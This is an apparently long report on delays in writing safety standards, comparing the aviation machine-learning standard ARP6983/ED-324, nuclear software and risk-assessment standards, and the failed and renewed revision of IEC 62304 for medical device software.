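Suppose a system must warn the crew when the aircraft is descending too fast near the ground. Engineers write a requirement with numbers in it, break it down into smaller requirements, and write code for each one. An auditor can trace any line of code back to its requirement, and any requirement to its code and tests. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test is missing or the code has no purpose, and the developer must explain which.

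A neural network that recognises runways in camera images breaks this chain between requirements and code. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, so engineers supply thousands of example images, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are good enough. The program that runs the network is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. An auditor could trace every line to a requirement for that arithmetic without learning how the network distinguishes a runway from a motorway.

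*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies the lack of a link between lines of code and requirements as a gap in certification. Code coverage tests are also inadequate, because a single test image can run nearly every line of the program without showing that the network works on the next image.

The problem is milder for less critical software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposed a way to certify such systems under the existing rules, partly because a new standard could take many years, as DO-178C had. The argument is sound for Level D, which sets no coverage target, but it does not help with functions at Levels A and B, where a failure could kill people.

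Under the committee's approach to machine learning, much of the evidence comes from the data and the trained model rather than the code. The committee calls this "learning assurance" in its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Developers set requirements for the system's performance and the quality of its data. They then check the model and the data processing it needs against those requirements as one unit, called a "machine learning constituent".

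*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the process as W-shaped. The usual diagram of software development is a V, with design going down one side and testing coming up the other. In the W, the first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly. Developers can reuse DO-178C and the equivalent standard for electronic hardware for much of the second V.

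The difficult step is accepting an error rate. A network that misses one runway in 10,000 can count as correct if its requirements allow that many misses, while under DO-178 the same failure in a conventional program would be a defect. The committee therefore had to decide when a measured error rate is low enough, and how to know that the test images represent the conditions the aircraft will encounter.

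### Seven publication dates

On 19 June 2019, SAE International, an association of engineers, announced its committee G-34, and EUROCAE announced its working group WG-114. SAE International (2019) stressed that the industry had to develop the standards together with its regulators. The two groups have worked as one committee ever since and plan to publish a single text, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

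The committee had more than 500 members, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2020 2021*, even though there are few aircraft manufacturers. Members came from Boeing, Airbus, airlines, engine makers and regulators, but also from Nvidia, Amazon and Toyota.

The first task was a report comparing existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. EUROCAE promised it within six months (*New working group*, 2019), but it took 22. SAE lists the report, *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), as published on 30 April 2021. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that the existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. A taxonomy of AI terms was due in 2021 but came out on 12 December 2024 (EUROCAE, 2024). It took 65 months, over a year longer than SC 42's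 vocabulary standard.

The main standard has had at least seven expected publication dates. Most come from EUROCAE's annual reports, most recently the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the table lists each of those forecasts under the last date of the period its report covers. The current target is on the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected publication | Months away, at most |
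|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | EUROCAE, annual report | 2022 | 19 |
| May 2022 | EUROCAE, annual report | 2023 | 19 |
| April 2023 | EUROCAE, annual report | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20 |
| December 2024 | EUROCAE, annual report | December 2025 | 12 |
| August 2025 | SAE International and EUROCAE, slides | June 2026 | 10 |
| December 2025 | EUROCAE, annual report | Third quarter of 2026 | 9 |
| December 2026 | EUROCAE, committee page | 31 December 2026 | 1 |

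In the 23 months from May 2021 to April 2023, the committee's expected publication date moved back by 24 months. The early forecasts were little more than guesses, because the committee had little text yet. EUROCAE's *Annual Report* for 2022–23 shows that the committee started writing the standard in 2022, the year it had first planned to publish it. Until then it had mostly been working out concepts, including the machine learning constituent.

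The forecasts improved in 2024, once a stable draft existed. In the two years of work since then, the expected date has slipped by one year. Doubling the committee's December 2024 estimate of 12 months would have come close, but doubling its May 2021 estimate of 19 months would have given a date in mid-2024, at least two and a half years too early.

Voting and comments came late and took less than half the time. SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was still working through them in August. The public consultation opened on 1 August, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), more than six years after the committee was announced. JTC 21, by comparison, finished EN 18286 about five months after its enquiry closed.

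On 5 December 2026, the committee's page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a meeting due two days later. The target date of 31 December probably only indicates the year. The same page gives 31 December 2024 for the taxonomy, which came out on 12 December that year, and 31 December 2020 for the first report, which SAE dates to April 2021. The project is late but has not stalled, and publication looks more likely in early 2027 than in December 2026.

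### What the first edition leaves out

The committee got as far as a stable draft partly by dropping the hardest material. At a plenary meeting in Brazil in December 2023, it was consolidating what SAE Update (2024) called a "minimum viable product", after several years spent resolving conflicting views. The August 2025 slides give the limits of this first edition:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers.
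- The model must stop learning before it enters service.
- No function above Level C may use it, which rules out any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.
- Human factors and information security are out of scope.

Each limit removes a dispute. A model that keeps learning in flight would no longer be the one the regulator approved. The cap at Level C lets the committee put off saying how much evidence would justify trusting a network with people's lives. The committee's slides present the cap as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. That is reasonable, but the most valuable uses of machine learning in the cockpit may need Level A or B.

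A second edition, still some way off, will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. By 30 June 2027, the committee aims to finish a study of how reinforcement learning differs from what ED-324 covers, and a use-case report that it once expected in late 2024. It is writing separate reports on human factors and security.

The SAE draft's name has changed along with its contents. In February 2023 it was still AS 6983, an "aerospace standard", according to the reference list of *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). By December 2023 it was ARP6983, an "aerospace recommended practice". Changing from a standard to a recommended practice matters less in aviation than at ISO, because aviation regulators already accept recommended practices as a means of compliance.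 The Air Current gives the example of ARP4761, on the safety assessment of aircraft systems. The title has also changed from products "implementing AI" to systems "implemented with machine learning", which describes the contents better.

### EASA's guidance in the meantime

Without waiting for the committee, EASA ran two research projects on neural networks from 2020 with Daedalean, a start-up developing AI for cockpits. The second took ten months, and EASA published it as a 136-page report. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* records that the agency used findings from both projects in its first guidance on machine learning, which it opened to public comment in April 2021. In the same month, the joint committee published its list of reasons why the existing standards did not fit machine learning.

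That first guidance covered Level 1 applications, which assist a human. EASA's levels describe how much the AI does and are separate from the levels in DO-178. In March 2024 EASA published a second issue that also covered Level 2, in which people and AI systems work together. The third, released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation. EASA says it is the last such paper planned under its current roadmap.

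EASA has therefore published draft guidance on reinforcement learning a year before the committee expects to finish studying the subject. Like NIST, EASA controls its own text. But its concept papers are guidance, and a manufacturer that follows one still has to agree with the agency on how to certify a particular product.

EASA is developing binding rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's official description of this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, presents it partly as a response to the AI Act.

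The proposal refers to the draft ED-324, and members of the committee have joined EASA's rulemaking group. This cooperation could shorten the wait for acceptance, since the regulator will know the text before publication. It also ties the two schedules together. ED-324 would give manufacturers a way to meet the rules on assurance, but its first edition leaves out human factors, which the proposal covers.

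If ED-324 appears in January 2027 and acceptance takes as long as it did for DO-178C, the FAA will recognise it in August 2028 and EASA will do so in October. Manufacturers would have waited more than nine years for an accepted standard that covers only part of machine learning, and only up to Level C.

### How much of the delay comes from machine learning

EUROCAE's other projects help show whether the AI group's slow progress is due to its subject or to the organisation. EUROCAE's working group on air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off vertically, first met in June 2019, the same month EUROCAE announced the AI group. By the end of 2024, the air taxi group had published 22 documents, while the AI group had published two reports and no standard.

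Air taxis were also new, and EASA was closely involved in both groups, so the gap isn't explained by novelty or a lack of interest from the regulator. The air taxi group had narrower tasks, such as guidance on charging equipment or on how to show the crew how much energy is left. EASA had already written the conditions that the aircraft must meet and gave the group lists of what it needed first. EUROCAE also set up a leaner publishing process for it. The number of documents exaggerates the difference, since ED-324 is a much bigger job than most of the 22. But the air taxi group could divide its subject into pieces that engineers knew how to handle.

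EUROCAE can work very fast when the subject is familiar and the need is urgent. During the pandemic, it published guidance on cleaning and disinfecting aircraft 124 days after creating the group to write it.

A third group's work on ordinary software was also delayed, which suggests that machine learning is not the only cause of delays. In February 2020 EUROCAE approved work on how to use off-the-shelf and open-source software in aircraft, which led to a supplement to DO-178C. In 2021 the group hoped to open its drafts to public consultation that September, but the consultation on the supplement took place in early 2025, more than three years late.

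The supplement and ED-324 both change what counts as evidence that aircraft software is safe. Companies have certified aircraft under the old rules for decades, and a weak new rule could allow a dangerous system to be certified, so people have good reasons to argue over every exception. Machine learning probably added years to ED-324 because the committee also had to invent part of the method. But even without that difficulty, a project that changes these rules of evidence can easily run several years late.

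## Nuclear power: digital controls and risk assessment

Nuclear regulators, like aviation regulators, license a design before anyone may operate it. Standards for computers in reactor safety systems have existed since 1982, so there are several revisions to compare. Researchers had also worked for more than 20 years on a method for estimating the risk of a whole plant before a committee began a standard for it, so it is possible to separate the time spent developing the method from the time spent writing the standard.

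### Software in reactor safety systems

The main international standard, IEC 60880, covers software that performs what IEC (2006) calls category A functions, the ones most important to safety, such as shutting down a reactor in an emergency. It has requirements for every stage of the software's life, from specification and design to testing and operation. IEC dates the first edition, then called IEC 880, to 30 September 1986 and the second to 9 May 2006.

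That is a gap of nearly 20 years, though IEC published a supplement in 2000. The 2006 edition also replaced that supplement, according to BSI's *BS IEC 60880:2006* (2006). Users therefore waited about 14 years for the first additions and another six for a single merged text. Europe adopted the merged text in October 2009, according to SIST's *EN 60880:2009* (2009), 41 months after IEC published it.

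The first edition of the US counterpart, IEEE 7-4.3.2, was IEEE's *American National Standard Application Criteria for Programmable Digital Computer Systems in Safety* (1982). The document history of IEEE's *7-4.3.2-2016* (2016) lists later editions in February 1994 and December 2003, after gaps of about 12 and 10 years. The 2016 edition is dated 25 August 2016.

These gaps show how long plants worked under each text. They are only an upper limit on how long a revision took, because a standard can go for years without anyone working on it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves US standards, requires a review at least every five years, but a committee can reaffirm the old text unchanged.

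The time a regulator takes to endorse a standard is easier to measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes regulatory guides, which describe methods its staff will accept. It endorsed the 2016 edition of the IEEE standard, with some exceptions and clarifications, in a notice of 25 July 2023 (NRC, 2023). That was 83 months after the edition was published, compared with the 19 months the FAA took to recognise DO-178C. The formal procedure took up little of that time. Its public part lasted about five months, starting when NRC published *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1374* (2023) in February 2023, six and a half years after the edition came out.

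### How a risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely chains of failures are. An analyst starts with an event that disturbs the plant, lists the systems that should respond, and works out what happens if each one fails.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start, but each fails one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. If one such blackout in ten lasts long enough to damage the reactor core, this chain leads to core damage once in 500,000 years (1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10). But the two generators may share a fuel tank. If bad fuel disables both one time in 500, core damage becomes six times as frequent, about once in 83,000 years.

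Most of the skill in a risk assessment lies in finding dependencies, such as a shared fuel tank, rather than in the arithmetic, which is easy. Mario Bonaca, a member of the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts, said at a meeting recorded in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000) that, in his experience, these assessments always revealed dependencies the specialists had not imagined, mostly in support systems. Two competent teams can therefore get quite different answers for the same plant, and a regulator needs some way to tell which assessments are good enough to rely on.

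Engineers divide risk assessment into three levels. Level 1 stops at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and land outside the plant.

### The years before the committee

The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which involved both a small leak and human error, renewed interest in the method.

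In 1984 the NRC completed a study of the state of the art in risk assessment, and in early 1991 it published a study that used improved techniques to assess five US plants. The NRC later called the 1991 study a significant turning point. Testimony from Congress's audit office, *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, dates the NRC's interest in using risk in regulation to the early 1980s, but the NRC did not issue a formal policy statement until August 1995. In that statement, the NRC encouraged the use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, according to its *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004).

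By then the method had been used extensively. The NRC had asked plant operators to examine their own plants for weaknesses, and its staff had reviewed all 76 submissions by mid-1998, according to the *Quarterly Status Report on the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan* (Callan, 1998). The reviews showed why a standard was necessary. Results varied partly because operators used different analytical tools, and the staff found some of their assumptions unacceptable.

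### From first draft to published standard

Work on a standard for probabilistic risk assessment began in September 1997. The NRC wanted its staff to develop standards with industry instead of writing new rules, and ASME, the US society of mechanical engineers, volunteered for this one. ASME changed its usual process to meet what *ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Jackson, 1999) called an "aggressive schedule". A small project team of experts wrote the text, and a larger committee with balanced membership would approve it. Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, congratulated the team on its success when the draft went out for public comment, three years before the standard came out.

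| Milestone | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First draft ready | July 1998 | 10 |
| Draft 10, for public comment | February 1999 | 17 |
| Draft 12, for public comment | June 2000 | 33 |
| Publication | 5 April 2002 | 55 |

Draft 10 drew 49 responses with more than 2,000 comments. The strongest complaint was that it was too prescriptive. Operators wanted to use their existing assessments, which varied widely in quality, and to get credit for the peer reviews the industry was already carrying out.

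The disagreement was about how strictly a standard should prescribe methods. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1999) explains that prescribing particular models could hold back better ones, while simply listing every model in use would make them all look equally credible. To address this, the project team specified what an assessment must cover, left most of the methods open, and required a peer review. In Draft 12 it added three categories of requirements for decisions that depend on the assessment to different degrees. It also dropped an appendix of generic failure data, which the committee thought might belong in a separate standard.

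In June 2000 the chair of the approving committee hoped for ASME's approval by the end of the year and ANSI's about a month later, but admitted that this was perhaps a bit optimistic. Publication took 21 months instead of seven, partly because of a further round of comments. In November 2000 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to encourage ASME to open Revision 13 to public comment, and Thadani, the head of the NRC's research office, urged ASME to do so.

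A mature method clearly helped with writing the standard, but apparently not with reaching agreement on it. ASME had a draft ready for public comment in 17 months, while the aviation committee needed more than six years to get its machine learning standard to that stage. But the ASME standard took 55 months in total, a year longer than the average for ISO standards published in the same year, and 38 of those months came after Draft 10. A forecaster who knows that a method is mature should shorten the estimate for the first draft, but not for the later stages.

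Two features of nuclear power limit how far even this lesson applies elsewhere. Reactors run for decades and change slowly, so a standard that took four and a half years still described the same machines when it came out. The NRC also licenses every plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant* (2000) that assessments of widely varying quality could meet the standard, and that NRC staff would still have to judge each one. That was tolerable because the staff would review each application anyway. A standard this loose would do much less good where nobody reviews products individually.

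### Getting the regulator's endorsement

In November 2002, the NRC published a draft guide endorsing the ASME standard, according to its *ACRS Review of Regulatory Guide, "An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy"*. It issued the guide for trial use in February 2004, 22 months after the standard came out. The NRC says it revised the guide after five trial applications.

The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* describes the resulting system, which has three parts: a guide, a standard and an independent review. The guide lists what an acceptable assessment must contain. An operator builds its assessment to an NRC-endorsed standard, and independent reviewers check it against that standard using an NRC-endorsed procedure. The NRC's staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns.

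Updating endorsements is slow. The latest version of the guide, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (December 2020), predates a heavily revised edition of the standard that came out in May 2022. In March 2025, the NRC was still planning the revision of the guide that would endorse the new edition. The staff expected the same revision to cover several other risk standards once they were ready, so a delay to one standard could hold up the endorsement of another.

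### The parts left for later

The 2002 standard covered failures inside the plant while it runs at full power. In her 1999 speech, Jackson had named four missing parts: a full Level 2, internal fires, external events such as earthquakes, and plants at low power or shut down. She looked forward to a draft of them by March 2000. Fires and external events were in the combined standard by February 2009. The full Level 2 standard arrived in June 2024, but the one for low power and shutdown had still not arrived at the end of 2025.

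ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) now run this work through a joint committee. The table shows where its newer projects stood at the end of 2025, based mainly on Murdoch and Gayler (2025), in *Standards Committee Report of Activities*. The date of the first advanced-reactor text comes from ASME's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard for Advanced Non-LWR Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), and the 2015 dates come from *Trial Use Standards*, a list from the retailer Accuris.

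| Subject | Trial version | Full standard | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reactors not cooled by ordinary water | December 2013 | February 2021 | 7.2 |
| Level 2, release of radioactive material | January 2015 | June 2024 | 9.4 |
| Level 3, harm outside the plant | 2017 | 2025 | About 8 |
| Low power and shutdown | March 2015 | None | More than 10 |
| Advanced water-cooled reactors | None | None, merged into the Level 1 standard | |
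| Several reactors on one site | None | None, in drafting | |

The joint committee had seven authorised standards, including the Level 1 standard, and had published four of them in full. This completion rate is less precise than the one for SC 42 because the list may omit projects that the societies dropped earlier.

The shutdown standard is the slowest. *2018 Status of “Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment”* (Wakefield, 2018) dates its authorisation to October 2003. The draft failed ballots in 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2013, and after the 2008 ballot the volunteers writing it answered more than 1,000 comments. Donald Wakefield, who chaired the group, thought the number of comments partly reflected disagreement about whether the standard was needed and what it should cover. A shut-down plant is also harder to model than one at full power, because its configuration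 keeps changing as crews open and repair systems. The group left out internal fires for that reason.

The committee planned to ballot the standard for advanced water-cooled reactors in September 2013, then postponed the ballot several times as the designers of small reactors and the NRC asked for changes. In 2025 it decided to put the requirements into the Level 1 standard instead. A register would list the project as cancelled, although most of the text had been written and will probably be kept.

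### Trial use

The categories used so far do not cover trial use. Under ANS rules, a committee can publish a draft for trial use without public review, after a ballot and approval by the society's standards board. Engineers can buy the text and apply it, but it is not yet an American National Standard. After the trial, the writers revise it based on comments and put it through the full procedure.

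One printing of ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* limits the trial period to 36 months unless the joint committee extends it, and another printing gives 24 months. But the three trial versions that became full standards took between seven and nine and a half years to do so.

One cause of delay is that a trial needs users. Seven outside groups tried out the shutdown standard, but few companies were ready to license an advanced reactor. Another cause is that the standards draw on each other. The shutdown group decided to wait at least six months after a successful ballot on the new edition of the Level 1 standard before holding its own next ballot. In 2018 Wakefield expected that edition in February 2019, but it came out in May 2022. Money was less of an obstacle than on some AI committees, since the NRC paid travel costs for participants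 who had no other support.

A trial version should not count as finished, because the members set out to produce a full standard. Nor should it count as stalled while the trial is on schedule. Under the 18-month test, the Level 2 standard would have counted as stalled in July 2016, halfway through its 36-month trial. It makes more sense to start the 18 months when the planned trial ends, including any extension. On that basis, the shutdown standard, whose extended trial ended in December 2018, has been stalled since mid-2020, even though its members were still meeting regularly in 2025. For someone who only needs a usable text, the date of the trial version matters more than whether the standard is classed as finished or stalled.

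Regulators can use trials too. The NRC endorsed the 2021 standard for advanced reactors in a trial guide on 21 March 2022, 13 months after the standard was published, according to the NRC's web page on the endorsement. The trial was meant to last two years from May 2022. In 2024 the NRC told the industry that it would complete the guide in 2025 and 2026, according to a letter from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. NEI was still objecting to a requirement the NRC had added about operators' "errors of commission", which are actions that make an accident worse, as when the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling.

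In August 2026 the NRC instead issued the guide for trial use again, with minimal changes. According to NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2026), the remaining technical issues are best resolved by testing the guide on real applications. Comments closed on 19 October, and another three years of trial use follow. The staff will write a new draft and ask for comments only after that, so a final endorsement is unlikely before 2030, about nine years after the standard came out. Companies can use the guide in the meantime, but the NRC does not treat it as its final position.

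### Nuclear documents on AI

Work on AI itself has barely reached the standards stage. IEC's *Nuclear facilities*, published in May 2023, is only a Technical Report. It explains the basics of AI, describes proven and possible uses in nuclear plants, and recommends a new working group to coordinate future standards. Its scope, reproduced in BSI's *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems artificial intelligence applications*, proposes a structure for a series and notes that some technical aspects of AI are still evolving. SC 42's work on functional safety also began with a report.

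The NRC published a five-year AI strategy in 2023, and in 2024 it issued a paper with the British and Canadian regulators on principles for AI in nuclear applications. Neither document sets requirements for plant operators.

Ordinary software is still a problem for risk assessment. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of many similar pumps, but past records are a poor guide to how often a program will fail, because it fails in situations its programmers did not foresee. In 1998 the NRC planned to demonstrate methods for assessing the reliability of digital systems by September 2000. In 2023 the group responsible for the Level 1 standard listed digital controls as a subject to revisit, after several years of heavy research by the industry.

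## Medical device software

Software failures are as hard to predict in medical devices as in reactors. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, therefore does not use the failure rate to determine how much care a program needs. Manufacturers must assume that the program will fail and base the decision on how badly someone could be hurt.

IEC published the standard in May 2006 and amended it in 2015. Its committees began work on a second edition in 2014, put drafts to three enquiry votes, and abandoned the project after just over seven years. Few failed projects are as well documented. A new attempt was still at the committee draft stage in October 2026.

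### What the standard does

IEC 62304 covers how a company develops and maintains software, while other standards cover what the finished product must do. Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz, who worked on the standard's revision, give the Therac-25 as the classic example of why the development process matters in their 2019 paper *IEC 62304 Ed. 2*. Programming errors in this radiation therapy machine of the 1980s led to massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and three patients died. Testing a finished program does not reliably catch such errors, so the standard also has requirements for planning, design, risk management and later changes.

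Like DO-178 in aviation, IEC 62304 requires more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Software is in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304, which was also a harmonised standard under the EU's old directive on medical devices. Värri and colleagues think following the standard may be the easiest way for a company to satisfy regulators about its software development.

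### The first attempt at a second edition

The project's exact start date is uncertain. Värri and colleagues write that work "(re)started" in October 2014, which implies earlier work. The introduction to the 2015 amendment, IEC's *Medical device software*, also mentions a second edition in progress. A German project record, DIN's *IEC 62304*, lists a committee draft from October 2012, but that draft may have been for the amendment. Counting from October 2014 is safest, though it may understate the project's length.

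In most respects the team planned a modest revision. It would keep the three classes, make significant changes only for a compelling reason, and make sure regulators could still accept the standard. It would also add cybersecurity, which manufacturers could mostly ignore when their devices ran on isolated networks.

The main change was that the new edition would cover all health software, which means any software for managing people's health or delivering care. This includes hospital record systems, many phone apps, and the software that prints patients' wristbands. The introduction to the third enquiry draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), explains that the scope was widened because patients and their families now use such software, as well as doctors and nurses.

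| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Work starts or restarts | |
| February 2018 | First enquiry | Failed |
| January 2019 | Third committee draft | Team answers the comments |
| 4 October to 27 December 2019 | Second enquiry | Passed in IEC, failed in ISO and CENELEC |
| 1 January to 26 March 2021 | Third enquiry | Almost certainly failed |
| Turn of 2021–22 | International project withdrawn | |
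| 16 February 2024 | CENELEC drops the European version | |

SIST's *Health software* (2021) and iTeh's *Health software* include notes that the committee's officers attached to later drafts, which give the details of the first two enquiries. The project belonged to an IEC committee on medical equipment and an ISO committee on health informatics, and CENELEC voted in parallel so that Europe could adopt the same text. The draft therefore needed three approvals each time, and in 2019 it got one.

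A task group then worked on the comments, and the third draft went out a year after the second vote closed. It replaced the section on safety classes with one on a "software process rigor level", although the team had originally meant to keep the classification unchanged. It also dropped a separate section on usability and added an annex linking the text to the EU's new Medical Device Regulation.

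The result of the third vote has to be inferred from later events. IEC's catalogue record, *Medical device software* (2006), shows that the responsible committees confirmed the old edition on 20 August 2021 and lists the revision as abandoned. The Johner Institute, a German medical software consultancy, dates the withdrawal to the turn of 2021–22.

### The objections

The Netherlands wanted both committees to reconsider the whole project. Pringle, a member of an online forum on quality management, posted the Dutch list of seven objections, several of which concern substance. The Dutch thought that the current edition has a fundamental flaw in how it handles risk management, that the revision did not fix it, and that the standard's risk classes did not match those regulators use. They also said that the way the team had widened the scope would prevent people from making full use of the standard.

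The last Dutch objection was that the team refused to deal with serious comments, even when countries submitted them repeatedly. Värri and colleagues describe a more open process, in which the team had to accept each comment or give sufficient reasons for rejecting it. But the officers' note on the third draft gives the Dutch some support. In it, the officers suggested leaving some comments for a later revision because they contained ideas and not specific changes. A country that thinks the whole approach is wrong cannot easily express that as replacement wording, so sorting comments this way works against the most basic objections.

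In 2019 the same paper reported that the draft resolved around 95% of the comments with the stakeholders' agreement. Risk management was still under discussion, and the three writers expected that discussion to produce something most countries could approve. The next vote failed in two of the three organisations, although a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from the paper that the project was nearly finished. The share of comments resolved is a poor guide to the outcome, because countries may base their votes on the few that remain.

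In July 2021, less than four months after the third vote closed, the same committees approved a Technical Specification on the quality of health and wellness apps, with 95% of participating countries in favour. NEN's *CEN ISO TS 82304-2 'Health software'* (2021) reports that the project team left all the technical comments for a future revision, because resolving them would have required another ballot. The specification was a lesser type of document, and because it was new, no device manufacturer had built its procedures around an earlier version. IEC 62304 had established users and a role in regulation, so countries had much more reason to insist on changes before publication.

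### How the failure looks in the records

The project would have passed the 18-month inactivity test throughout its last four years. From February 2018 until its withdrawal, it never went more than 15 months without a new draft, vote or decision. The warning sign was its repeated failed votes, which an inactivity test cannot detect.

European records have the opposite problem, because CENELEC formally dropped its version about two years after the international project ended. ISS (2021), a record from the Serbian standards body, shows that Serbia deleted its national version on the same day. Someone counting European cancellations by year would date this failure to 2024, and from September 2022 would have found a stalled project on the register.

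The 2026 rules would have ended the project much earlier. They require a project to reach its first enquiry by month 30, and this one reached it in month 40, counting from October 2014. Even with the full 12-month extension, it would have had to reach the final draft stage by October 2018, but the volunteers worked on it for another three years after that.

Manufacturers lost less than they might have because they could keep using the old edition. When a committee fails to finish the first standard on a subject, users have no earlier edition to fall back on.

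### The second attempt

In Jama Software's webinar transcript *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, says the new project started from a two- or three-page design specification produced by the old one. The specification is now the working draft and sets the limits of the revision. Most national committees accept it, though not all are happy with it, and the team tries not to depart from it for fear that this project will be stopped too.

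Agreeing on the main choices before writing the full text is a sensible response to what went wrong. The choices are still fairly ambitious. The scope still covers all health software. Two levels replace the three classes; the lower roughly matches class A, and the upper combines B and C. The section on legacy software, meaning programs that predate the standard, moves to an annex, partly because, in Kaestner's view, some companies have used it to cheat.

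The team has 73 experts, of whom about 25 are active. The text was ready to become a committee draft on 25 April 2025, according to IEC's *Health software*, an entry in the Serbian database. The text drew just under 1,500 comments. Kaestner and Furlong's rough guess, in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, is that three people discussing each comment for an average of five minutes would need 47 working days of combined time, or about three weeks each.

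In practice it took far longer. The comment period probably ended by August 2025, and on 2 July 2026 the Johner Institute still expected the second committee draft in the coming weeks. JTC 21 worked through nearly as many comments on EN 18286 and completed a formal vote in 23 weeks, helped by a legal deadline and a week-long meeting. Most of the delay at this stage seems to come from the wait between meetings of busy volunteers rather than from discussion.

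The team has also reduced what the new edition will require for AI. The first committee draft contained new requirements for planning AI development. By July 2026, the AI material was in an annex that offers guidance but adds no requirements, according to *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), an article by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that relays a report from the German engineering association VDE. Kaestner says AI's limited role is deliberate, since IEC is developing separate standards on it. This removes one source of dispute, but manufacturers will also have to wait for those standards.

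Forecasts of the publication date differ by about a year. IEC (2026) gives a target of 2028 in its April 2026 business plan, and its project forecast is October 2028. The Johner Institute expects a final draft no earlier than 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. The later date is more plausible, but even 2029 assumes that the draft passes its first enquiry, which its predecessor did not.

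The new time limits leave little time to recover from a failed vote. IEC must have registered the project by April 2025, so it has to reach the final draft stage by April 2028 at the latest, or April 2029 with the full extension. If the draft failed its enquiry vote in 2027, the committee would have perhaps 18 months to revise the text, hold another enquiry and prepare a final draft. The previous team took 20 months just to get from the start of its first enquiry to the start of its second.

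If IEC publishes the second edition in October 2028, it will have taken 14 years from the restart in 2014, but the registers will show a cancelled project of about seven years followed by a successful one of perhaps four. Kaestner also expects regulators to allow a transition of two or possibly three years, so some companies may not have to use the new text until late 2031.

Long gaps between editions are common in this field. IEC published the third edition of IEC 60601-1, the basic safety standard for electrical medical equipment, in 2005 and has amended it since. It plans to publish the fourth edition in 2030. The committees responsible for particular kinds of equipment will then need to revise their own standards to match, and IEC expects the first of these revisions in 2032.

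### The Medical Device Regulation

The failed revision also left a gap in the standards for EU law. The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017 to replace its older directives, so the Commission needed a new standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC, which usually accept such requests, refused the first in 2020. The Commission adopted a second in 2021 and later extended its deadline.

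About four years passed between the medical device law and the request that led to work on its standards. The medical committees had a fixed text but started their formal task late, and their standards were not ready on time. The AI Act standards were also late. The request for them came before the final law, so JTC 21 had to work from a changing text.

Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues say IEC 62304 is expected to become a harmonised standard under the regulation by May 2028. IEC forecasts the second edition for five months later, so CENELEC will probably miss the date unless it adapts the existing edition, even if the international project runs on schedule.

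A European version needs annexes that match each part of the standard to the legal requirements it covers. The Johner Institute reports that a CENELEC group plans to prepare them alongside the new edition, to avoid a further wait after publication. In the meantime, the institute considers the amended 2006 text the state of the art. A company can use it as evidence of good practice, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity with the regulation.

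### Standards for devices that use AI

Medical committees have started several projects on AI, and national bodies have already published guidance on a subject that one of those projects covers. BSI, the British standards body, and AAMI, a US association that writes standards for medical technology, published BS/AAMI 34971 in 2023. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the usual standard for managing medical device risks, to machine learning.

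| Document | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Risk management for machine learning | Published in 2023 |
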